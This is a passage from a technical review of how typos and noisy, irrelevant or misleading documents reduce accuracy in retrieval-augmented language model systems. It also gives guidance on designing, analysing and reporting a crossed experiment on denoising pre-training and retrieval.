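Typos often push the right passage down the list of results without removing it. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave each word in a question a 20% chance of a typo and tested two dense retrievers on four sets of questions. With ModernBERT Embed, the share of questions with an answer among the first five passages fell by an average of 14.8% in relative terms, while the share with an answer among the first 100 fell by 6.2%. For an older retriever, Contriever, the drops were 22.2% and 12.0%.

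A reranker, a slower but more accurate model that rescores the top results, can recover some of these passages. Averaged over typos and several kinds of rewording, reranking improved the search results by 16.6% for altered questions and 7.4% for the originals. The number of correct answers rose by 8.5% and 1.8% respectively, so reranking also narrowed the gap between altered and original questions.

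Giving the model more passages also recovers hits but can make the answers worse. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested Flan-T5-base, a small, older model, on 500 questions. Going from two passages to five raised hits from 72.6% to 83.4% but lowered the answers' F1 score from 51.0 to 42.6. Three passages gave the best F1 score, 54.0. Part of the decline may be due to truncation. The prompt put the question after the passages, and the system cut off the input at 512 tokens, so some long prompts may have lost their question. Models that accept longer prompts should have less trouble.

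### How typos affect the answers

Typos do much less harm when the search finds the correct documents. Perçin and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, once with no documents and once with only the correct ones. Typos caused large losses when the models answered from memory. With the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, especially when only 10% of the words had typos. This supports the idea that a passage helps by supplying the correct spelling next to the answer.

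In the complete system, most of the loss on Natural Questions came from the search. Perçin and colleagues tested a combination of BGE and Llama-3.1-8B with typos in 10% of words. Changes in the final result for a question had a correlation of 0.35 with changes in the search results, but only 0.06 with changes in the model's answers when it had the correct documents. The 0.35 correlation is modest, partly because a model can still answer correctly when the search no longer returns a relevant passage.

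Cao and colleagues' results show the same link across datasets. The table gives the relative drops that typos caused when the system used ModernBERT Embed. The drop in correct answers is averaged over nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

| Questions | Drop in hits | Drop in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (often obscure subjects) | 22.5% | 20.6% |
| Natural Questions | 13.5% | 10.1% |
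| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| EntityQuestions (simple facts) | 11.0% | 11.5% |

The two drops are similar, as the formula predicts when a model rarely answers correctly after a miss. Accuracy is then roughly the hit rate multiplied by accuracy after a hit, so a 20% fall in hits produces about a 20% fall in accuracy. A larger model helps only a little because it depends on the same search results as a smaller one. On PopQA, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 23.8% and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 19.3%.

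Some of the loss comes from typos that change a question's meaning. In a small sample from Natural Questions, annotators judged that about 13% of the misspelled questions no longer had their original meaning. They applied a strict rule, rejecting any question with more than two altered characters in a name.

### Comparisons with and without retrieval

Cao and colleagues also compared the same models with and without retrieval. On PopQA, altering the question lowered scores by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it. Retrieval roughly doubled the relative drop, the opposite of its effect in the invented example.

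However, these averages combine typos with four kinds of rewriting, such as making a question more polite or translating it into Afrikaans and back. Informal wording barely affected the models without retrieval, but it still lowered the hit rate. Typos affect a model's memory as well as the search, so the difference between models with and without retrieval might be smaller for typos. The paper doesn't give separate averages for typos in either setup.

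Retrieval can still be worth using when it makes the drop larger. Suppose a model scores 25% on clean questions without retrieval and 55% with it. If altering the questions lowered those scores by a relative 10.8% and 22.5%, the model would score 22% without retrieval and 43% with it, so retrieval would still almost double its accuracy.

The two studies are compatible. Retrieval reduces the loss when a change to the question mainly prevents the model from recalling a fact and the search still works, but adds to the loss when the change disrupts the search more than it disrupts the model. Whether retrieval helps with typos depends on the retriever, the length of the questions and how reliably the model recalls facts about the subject, so developers need to test their system with their own questions.

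### Retrievers trained on typos

Since most of the loss comes from the search, training the retriever on misspelled questions is an obvious remedy. *QE-RAG* does this with contrastive training, which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q', d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(q', d^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q', d_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $q'$ is the vector of the misspelled question, $d^+$ is the vector of the passage that answers the original question, and the $d_j^-$ are vectors of other passages. The function $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. Training moves the misspelled question's vector toward that of the right passage and away from those of the wrong ones.

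The researchers fine-tuned two copies of BGE on HotpotQA, one with clean questions and one with a set in which 20% of the questions contained errors. They also trained a model to correct the question using the retrieved passages. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average F1 score on six datasets.

| System | No questions corrupted | 40% of questions corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retriever | 39.3 | 32.2 | 7.1 points |
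| Typo-trained retriever | 39.7 | 33.7 | 6.0 points |
| Typo-trained retriever and question correction | 39.7 | 35.2 | 4.5 points |

The typo-trained retriever removed about 15% of the loss, and adding the correction step brought this to 37%. The retriever scored higher than the ordinary one on all six datasets when 40% of questions were corrupted, so the benefit is probably real, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. (The paper's results for its other model, Qwen2, appear to be in the wrong rows at this noise level.)

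The 40% is the share of questions that were corrupted, and the rest were clean. If scores on the clean questions didn't change, the average loss on a corrupted question was 2.5 times the figure in the table, or about 18 points with the ordinary retriever, 15 with the typo-trained one and 11 with correction as well. The study reports no results without retrieval, so it shows that these changes improve retrieval but not whether retrieval itself reduces the loss.

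The correction model needed special training. When the researchers only prompted Llama 3 to correct each question before searching, it over-corrected so badly that its F1 score on clean TriviaQA questions fell from 63.3 to 34.0.

Another approach is to change how the retriever represents words. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), cited by Perçin and colleagues, built a retriever on CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that forms each word's vector from its characters, and trained it to rank passages for a misspelled question as it would for the correct one. In the earlier experiments, the character-based CANINE kept more of its score under character noise than subword models did, which suggests that using characters should help a retriever too. That test changed 10% of all characters, so the advantage may be smaller with ordinary typos.

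The retriever can also be trained with denoising. Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a dense retriever to correct typos, which are much closer to the errors in users' questions than the blanked-out text and shuffled sentences BART was trained on.

ModernBERT's retriever lost less to typos than Contriever did. Masked-word training is unlikely to be the main reason, because Contriever is built on BERT, which also learned by predicting masked words. Cao and colleagues suggest that this training helps ModernBERT's retriever cope with noise, but they also mention ModernBERT's newer and more varied training data, which is a more likely reason for the difference. The advantage was limited to certain changes. Translating questions into Afrikaans and back lowered the hit rate of ModernBERT's retriever slightly more than Contriever's.

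### Errors in the documents

Errors in a document can affect both the search and the answer. In the test on scanned historical documents described earlier, the model always received the right text, so the test measured only the loss in answer accuracy after retrieval had succeeded. In a real archive, the search system would first have to find the damaged text, and a keyword search for "Iceland" would miss a page where the scanner had read the capital "I" as a lowercase "l".

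An error in a document can also corrupt the answer itself, which an error in a question usually can't. If a scanner misreads 1912 as 1972, a model that follows the document will answer incorrectly.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested how errors in documents affect accuracy on 700 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. For each question, a language model wrote a short reference article that included the correct answer, then produced corrupted versions of it. Some had typos in the numbers, while others gave a wrong answer in the same confident style. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three levels of severity for each kind of corruption.

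| Model | No retrieval | Clean documents | Number typos | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 96.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 95.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 88.6% | 27.2% |

Number typos lowered accuracy by between 3.5 and 10 points, and all five models remained well above their accuracy without retrieval. Wrong answers in the documents lowered all five below that level, although the gap for Opus is small enough to be uncertain. Changing the answer shows what can happen when a scanning error turns one valid date or quantity into another, although it is not corruption in the sense used for questions.

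The result for number typos is probably too favorable. The correct option was still identifiable from the corrupted articles, and a model given four options can match a damaged number to the closest one. Someone who asks an open question, such as the year of a treaty, would get the wrong number.

Knowing the subject didn't guarantee that a model would reject a false document. Without retrieval, Qwen3-32B was more accurate than Opus, but with false documents its accuracy was 45 points lower. A test on clean documents would not have shown this gap, since all five models scored at least 98.6% there.

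Cho and colleagues (2024) ran a worst-case test of a retrieval system by searching for small typos in documents that would make the system fail.

### Replacing passages with irrelevant ones

An irrelevant document lowers the hit rate if it replaces a useful one. If it appears alongside the useful one, it affects only how well the model uses what the search found.

In Muthyam's test, each retrieved passage had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. The table gives averages over four configurations of the system. "Exact match" is the share of answers that agree completely with the reference answer.

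| Chance of replacement | Hits | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 42.1% | 54.8 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 37.3% | 48.5 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 33.9% | 44.2 |

The fall in hits follows directly from the design, because removing a fifth of the passages removes the right one about a fifth of the time. The accompanying fall in accuracy is more useful. From 10% to 30% replacement, hits fell by 15.0 points and exact matches by 8.2, or about 0.55 points for each point of hits. The questions didn't change, so this ratio is a rough estimate of $A_{\text{hit}} - A_{\text{miss}}$, and it is close to the 50 points assumed in the invented example.

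Each configuration in the table had one run per noise level. Muthyam ran separate tests with three seeds at 20% replacement, and the standard deviation of F1 was about one point. With three runs, this gives a 95% interval of roughly ±2.5 points for a configuration's average. F1 fell by 4.3 to 6.3 points from one noise level to the next, so the random choice of which passages to replace is unlikely to explain the downward trend. The seeds didn't change the 500 questions, so the interval doesn't cover variation from the choice of questions.

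Only one of the four configurations has published results for both clean and corrupted retrieval. With 20% replacement, its hits fell from 85.0% to 70.6% and its exact matches from 45.4% to 38.0%.

*RAGStress* also included documents filled with related but supposedly uninformative text, and all five models still scored 94% or more on average. But these documents must have revealed many of the answers, because Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 42.3% without documents to 94.0% with them. The result therefore doesn't show that the models can ignore irrelevant material.

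### Adding random documents

Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) reported that adding random documents to the prompt could make answers more accurate. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect and then changed the experimental settings. One of their experiments used the results of a real search. In all the others, including those below, the prompt contained the passage with the answer, so the results measure accuracy when retrieval has found that passage.

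The original prompt included an instruction to answer in at most five tokens, and the system cut off every response after 15. It also supplied the prompt as plain text, without the chat format used to train instruction-tuned models. The table shows how Llama 3's accuracy changed as the researchers removed these restrictions.

| Settings | Answer passage only | With 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
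| Original | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat format | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Chat format, limit of 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Same, without the five-token instruction | 87.0% | 85.1% |

With the original settings and no documents, nearly three quarters of the model's responses contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer. Adding random documents happened to prevent this, so they appear to raise accuracy by 53 points. With the chat format alone, adding documents lowered accuracy because the model wrote longer responses, and the 15-token limit cut off more of them when there were more documents.

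Under the last settings, 14 random documents lowered the accuracy of all five models tested, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, they raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 2.2 points, so random documents can still help slightly, depending on the wording. An evaluator who finds that noise improves accuracy should read some of the responses before looking for a deeper explanation.

The position of the answer can matter more than the number of random documents. Under the original settings, Llama 2 with 14 random documents scored 58.7% when the answer passage was next to the question and 35.5% when it was farthest away. Typos may also reduce accuracy when the right passage is still retrieved, because a lower rank may put it where the model uses it less well.

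Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, had GPT-4.1-mini label each document as supportive, background or irrelevant before answering. They report that its F1 score fell only slightly when random documents made up about 70% of the set. They didn't run the same noise test on an ordinary retrieval system, so the labeling may not be why the drop was small.

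### Passages that look relevant

Random documents are an easy test because they are usually unrelated to the question. A misspelled question is more likely to return passages about a similar name or a related subject, which are harder to ignore. In Mazuryk and colleagues' reproduction of the original experiment, Llama 2 scored 56.5% with only the answer passage. Adding 14 random documents raised this to 58.7%, but adding 14 highly ranked passages without the answer lowered it to 41.4%. The exact figures are unreliable because the restrictive prompt and token limit affected these tests too, but the large difference still suggests that related passages do more harm than random ones.

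Misleading passages can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tested eight models on a fact-checking dataset designed to produce misleading search results. All eight were less accurate with five retrieved documents than with none. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.9%, and Claude 3.5's from 74.5% to 68.6%. When the models received only misleading documents, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 46.0%, and o4-mini's from 63.7% to 33.4%.

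A model's accuracy without retrieval is therefore not a safe estimate of its accuracy after a miss. In the invented example, retrieval missed on 35% of misspelled questions, and the model still answered a quarter of those correctly. If misleading passages reduced that to a tenth, overall accuracy would be 57% instead of 62%, and the loss from typos would grow from 13 points to 18.

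## Designing and writing up a test of both remedies

None of the studies described so far varies both the training objective and retrieval while holding everything else fixed. An experiment that did so could test whether denoising pre-training and retrieval each reduce the accuracy lost to typos, and how much the two benefits overlap.

### The crossed design

The experiment compares autoregressive models with models trained by denoising. Every model answers the same questions with and without retrieved passages, and with and without typos, which gives eight accuracy scores and four drops due to typos.

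1. Pre-train several models with each objective on the same text, using a different seed for each model.
2. Fine-tune all of them on the same clean questions, half of them accompanied by passages. Leaving typos out of this stage keeps the models from adapting to the test noise.
3. Add typos to the test questions once, save the results, and give every model the same corrupted questions.
4. Search once with each clean question and once with its corrupted version. Save both sets of passages and give every model the same ones.
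5. Record whether each answer is right, item by item.

Because all the models receive the same passages, a difference between them can't come from the search. An extra condition pairs the corrupted question with the passages found for the clean question, to show how much of the loss the search causes. Open questions are better than multiple choice because guessing adds almost nothing to the scores on open questions.

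NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, describes preregistration as best practice. Here, that means choosing the corruption severity, the main score and the planned comparisons before running the models. The guidance also recommends tuning prompts on items that are not used for the reported results. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of items for tuning, but it adds in a footnote that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. A few hundred tuning items would be plenty here, leaving more for the test, which needs thousands to measure small differences between drops in score.

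### Matching the models

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) provides a template for this test. It compares autoregressive and masked diffusion models with 7 million to 2 billion parameters, using the same basic architecture and training settings for both. The models differ in their inputs, what they predict, and whether they can use the words to the right of a position.

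The last difference, reading in both directions, comes with the denoising objective, so an advantage for denoising could come from that rather than from practice at repairing text. Comparing two encoder-decoder models whose encoders both read in both directions could separate these explanations. One would be trained to restore damaged passages, as BART is, and the other to write the second half of an undamaged passage from the first.

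Matching the other features involves some choices:

- **Size.** BART has about 10% more parameters than a BERT model of equivalent size, partly because its decoder needs extra connections to the encoder. Matching the number of layers therefore doesn't match the number of parameters.
- **Compute.** An autoregressive model learns from nearly every token it reads, but a masked diffusion model learns only from the blanks, which are half the tokens on average. Equal compute therefore gives the two models different numbers of predictions to learn from.
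- **Settings.** Lewis and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and one part of the architecture separately for each objective, because identical settings can put one method at a disadvantage. A fair test gives each objective the same number of tuning attempts and judges them on clean text.

When training stops also affects the comparison. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind for 20,000 steps on 50 million tokens of children's stories, about six and a half passes through the text. The autoregressive model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. Testing only the final versions would compare an overtrained model with an undertrained one. Training on more text and testing several checkpoints reduces this problem.

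Vicentino also warns against comparing the two models' validation losses, because predicting the next token and predicting a masked token are different tasks. Accuracy on the same clean questions is a better check of whether both models learned about equally well.

### A worked result

Suppose the experiment produces these absolute drops, in percentage points.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Benefit of retrieval |
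|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Denoising | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Benefit of denoising | 3 | 1 | |

The average benefit of denoising is $(3+1)/2 = 2$ points, and that of retrieval is $(5+3)/2 = 4$ points. The overlap is the benefit of denoising without retrieval minus its benefit with retrieval:

$$(12-9) - (7-6) = 2$$

Denoising alone reduces the 12-point drop by 3 points, and retrieval alone reduces it by 5. If these benefits simply added up, using both remedies would reduce the drop by $3+5 = 8$ points, to 4, but it is actually 6. Retrieval alone leaves a drop of 7, so a developer who already uses it should expect denoising to reduce the drop by only 1 point. The average benefit of denoising, 2 points, is higher because it includes the 3-point reduction without retrieval.

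The two remedies can overlap even if they work in different ways, because retrieval leaves less loss for denoising to remove. For example, if denoising always removed a quarter of the loss, it would save 3 of the 12 points lost without retrieval and 1.75 of the 7 points lost with it, which is an overlap of 1.25 points.

All three results need a confidence interval, and the interval for the overlap is the widest. Each of the four drops has a weight of one half in an average benefit and a weight of one in the overlap. If the errors in the four drops are unrelated, the overlap's standard error is twice that of an average benefit, so measuring the overlap as precisely takes four times as many items.

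The table gives 95% intervals for a test with 2,000 questions in which typos switch 20% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The last column assumes that all runs of an objective share half of the item-level variance. It also assumes that the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points for a model's average drop and 1 point for its benefit from retrieval.

| Result | Estimate | One run per objective, questions and typos only | Five runs per objective, training included |
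|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of denoising | 2 points | 0.1 to 3.9 | −0.5 to 4.5 |
| Benefit of retrieval | 4 points | 2.1 to 5.9 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Overlap | 2 points | −1.8 to 5.8 | −1.3 to 5.3 |

With one training run per objective, denoising appears to help, but the interval around its estimated benefit applies only to the two models tested. When the interval also accounts for variation between training runs, it includes zero. Retrieval's benefit remains clear because each model is tested with and without retrieval, which cancels much of the difference between runs.

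Under these assumptions, a test would need about 20 training runs with each objective and 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point benefit from denoising. Few groups could afford that many runs except with small models.

### Separating the clean gap from the loss caused by noise

A model can be more accurate on noisy text because it loses less or because it was more accurate to begin with. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, separated these two effects when comparing autoregressive and diffusion models. They studied chips that calculate imprecisely, which has the effect of adding random noise to a model's weights. Their results don't show how models handle typos, but the same calculation works for corrupted input:

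$$\text{noisy}_B - \text{noisy}_A = (\text{clean}_B - \text{clean}_A) + (\text{drop}_A - \text{drop}_B)$$

In one of their tests on school mathematics, weight noise lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 74.8% to 51.2% and LLaDA's from 70.2% to 62.8%. LLaDA lost 16.2 points less than Llama-3, going from 4.6 points behind to 11.6 points ahead.

Now suppose that, in the invented experiment with retrieval, typos lower the autoregressive models' accuracy from 62% to 55% and the denoising models' from 60% to 54%. The denoising models are slightly more robust, since they lose 6 points instead of 7, but they start 2 points behind. Users would therefore get more right answers from the autoregressive models, even on misspelled questions.

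Feng and colleagues also tested small matched pairs of models, with 45 and 125 million parameters, using four training seeds. These pairs are useful because the large public models they tested were not matched, and even the prompts differed, with five solved examples for LLaDA and eight for Llama-3. For the small pairs, they compared the percentage increase in validation loss, which is still hard to interpret when the two losses measure different tasks.

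Their results also show why an evaluator should fix the answering procedure in advance. When LLaDA used 64 steps to write an answer, weight noise caused a relative drop of 40.4%. With 512 steps the drop was 3.9%, but each answer took almost eight times as long. A test of typos should likewise report the number of steps and the computation per answer. Otherwise, a diffusion model could appear more robust only because it used more steps.

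### What public models can show

Most evaluators can't pre-train their own models. The best public substitute is probably the set of paired encoders and decoders from *Seq vs Seq*, which were trained on the same text, have the same layer sizes, and differ only in training objective and attention direction. The encoders aren't designed to generate answers, so the test would need classification or multiple-choice questions, with a passage added in the retrieval condition.

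The suite has one pair at each size, so it can't show how much the result varies between training seeds, though an advantage for the encoders at every size would be encouraging. The project also released more than 200 checkpoints, which can show whether a difference persists during training, but checkpoints from the same run don't count as separate runs.

The available models determine which claims a test can support.

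| Models | Claim about denoising | Claim about retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, several runs each | The objective changed the drop in this setup | Retrieval changed the drop for models trained this way |
| Matched, one run each | One model lost less, possibly because of its objective | Retrieval changed the drop for these models |
| Unmatched public models | One model lost less, for unknown reasons | Retrieval changed the drop for these models |
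| One commercial model | None | Retrieval changed the drop for this system |

The retrieval half of the experiment works with almost any model, because it compares the same model with and without retrieved passages. The denoising half needs matched models, including some trained without denoising, which the BillSum study lacked.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering tests, warns that a provider can change a commercial model's behavior without changing the model's name. If an evaluator runs all the clean questions in one week and all the noisy ones in the next, an update between the two runs could look like an effect of typos. Asking the clean and noisy questions in a single random order avoids this.

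### A specimen report

Here is how an evaluator might report the invented result.

| Model | Retrieval | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Absolute drop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | No | 32.0% | 20.0% | 12.0 ± 2.2 points |
| Denoising | No | 30.0% | 21.0% | 9.0 ± 2.2 points |
| Autoregressive | Yes | 62.0% | 55.0% | 7.0 ± 2.2 points |
| Denoising | Yes | 60.0% | 54.0% | 6.0 ± 2.2 points |

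> Retrieval reduced the accuracy lost to typos by an average of 4.0 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.6). Denoising models lost 2.0 points less than autoregressive models on average, but the interval (−0.5 to 4.5) includes zero. The overlap between the two benefits was 2.0 points (−1.3 to 5.3), which is too uncertain to interpret. Autoregressive models with retrieval had the highest accuracy on misspelled questions. The test used 2,000 open questions and five pre-training runs of a 400-million-parameter model per objective. Each question had one typo, which affected 11% of its words and 2% of its characters on average. Typos lowered the share of searches that found the right passage from 78% to 68%. The intervals cover variation in questions, typos and training runs. Before testing, reviewers removed 60 questions whose typo had changed the answer. Responses without a readable answer counted as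 wrong (0.6% on clean text and 1.1% on noisy text).

Evaluators need to explain what their intervals cover, because equally wide intervals can cover different sources of variation. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) is a good example. It averages each problem's results over the training seeds, resamples the problems, and explains that the resulting intervals leave out variation between training runs. It then reports the results for each seed separately. An evaluator with too few training runs to compute an interval covering both sources of variation can do the same.

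The report should also give intervals for the differences it discusses, so that readers don't have to compare the intervals of separate scores. Those intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their intervals overlap, and the second model may not really be better. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would still overlap slightly, but the difference would be 4 ± 3.1 points even without pairing, which excludes zero.

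### Rewriting an overclaim

An abstract might summarize the invented result like this:

> Denoising pre-training and retrieval make language models robust to noisy text.

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, asks authors whether their main claims match their results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalize. This sentence doesn't match the results, because the interval for denoising includes zero and the models still lost 6 points with both remedies. It also generalizes too far, because the experiment tested only one kind of noise, at one severity, on models of one size.

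The data support a narrower sentence:

> With one typo per question, retrieval reduced the accuracy drop of 400-million-parameter models by an average of 4.0 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.6), but the effect of denoising pre-training was unclear.

"Unclear" is more accurate than "absent", because the interval for denoising also includes a benefit of more than 4 points.

### A checklist for reporting

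Several organizations publish general checklists. In its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* for papers on language technology, ACL Rolling Review asks for the number of items, the software versions, and whether each result is a single run, an average or a maximum. NeurIPS asks authors to explain how they calculated their error bars and which sources of variation the bars cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a measure of uncertainty and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs.

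NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the US standards agency's January 2026 draft of its own guidance, and NAAIMES builds on that draft. The list below combines the general advice with details specific to corrupted input.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corruption code | The program, its version and settings, and the corrupted texts if possible |
| Location of errors | Which parts of the prompt contain errors and which words are protected |
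| Realized severity | Shares of words and characters changed, and the number of unchanged items |
| Answer check | How many corrupted items people checked and how many no longer had the same answer |
| Test items | Source, language, number, and any groups of related items |
| Draws and seeds | Noise draws per item, answers per input, training runs, and the seeds for each |
| Models | Exact version, provider, size, tokenizer, training data and test dates |
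| Prompts and decoding | Full prompts, temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and number of steps |
| Retrieval | Documents, search system, number and order of passages, and hits on clean and noisy questions |
| Results | Clean and noisy accuracy in every condition, with results for each item |
| Intervals | Confidence level, method, unit of resampling and sources of variation covered |
| Exclusions | Number and reason for each condition, including unreadable answers |
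| Tuning and compute | Settings tried, data used to choose them, and total compute, including failed runs |

Exclusions need particular care because typos in a question can make the model's answer harder for a scoring program to read. Suppose a model answers 1,200 of 2,000 noisy questions correctly, and the program can't read another 100 answers. Accuracy is 60% if the unreadable answers count as wrong but 63% if the evaluator leaves them out, which hides 3 points of the loss. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports that in one audit, its program could read 308,456 of 309,612 outputs (99.63%). A robustness study should report both counts separately for clean and noisy text so that readers can judge the effect of exclusions.

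Clean results also help catch mistakes. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early scores with those that developers report and to investigate large differences. That check would have caught the problem described earlier with Dream's mathematics score.

Publishing the seeds doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the test, because some providers don't promise the same output for the same seed and a model may become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available in August 2026. Of the seven claims and assumptions it audited, only one still had strong support, and finding the problems required no new data. Saved responses let other researchers recheck the scoring and intervals even when the model is unavailable.

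Under NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), reviewers consider whether another team could rerun a benchmark from the paper. Publishing more of the test set makes this easier, but later models may be trained on the published questions, so ISED recommends keeping some private. For a robustness test, the evaluator can publish the corruption program and a sample of original and corrupted questions, and keep the rest for testing future models.
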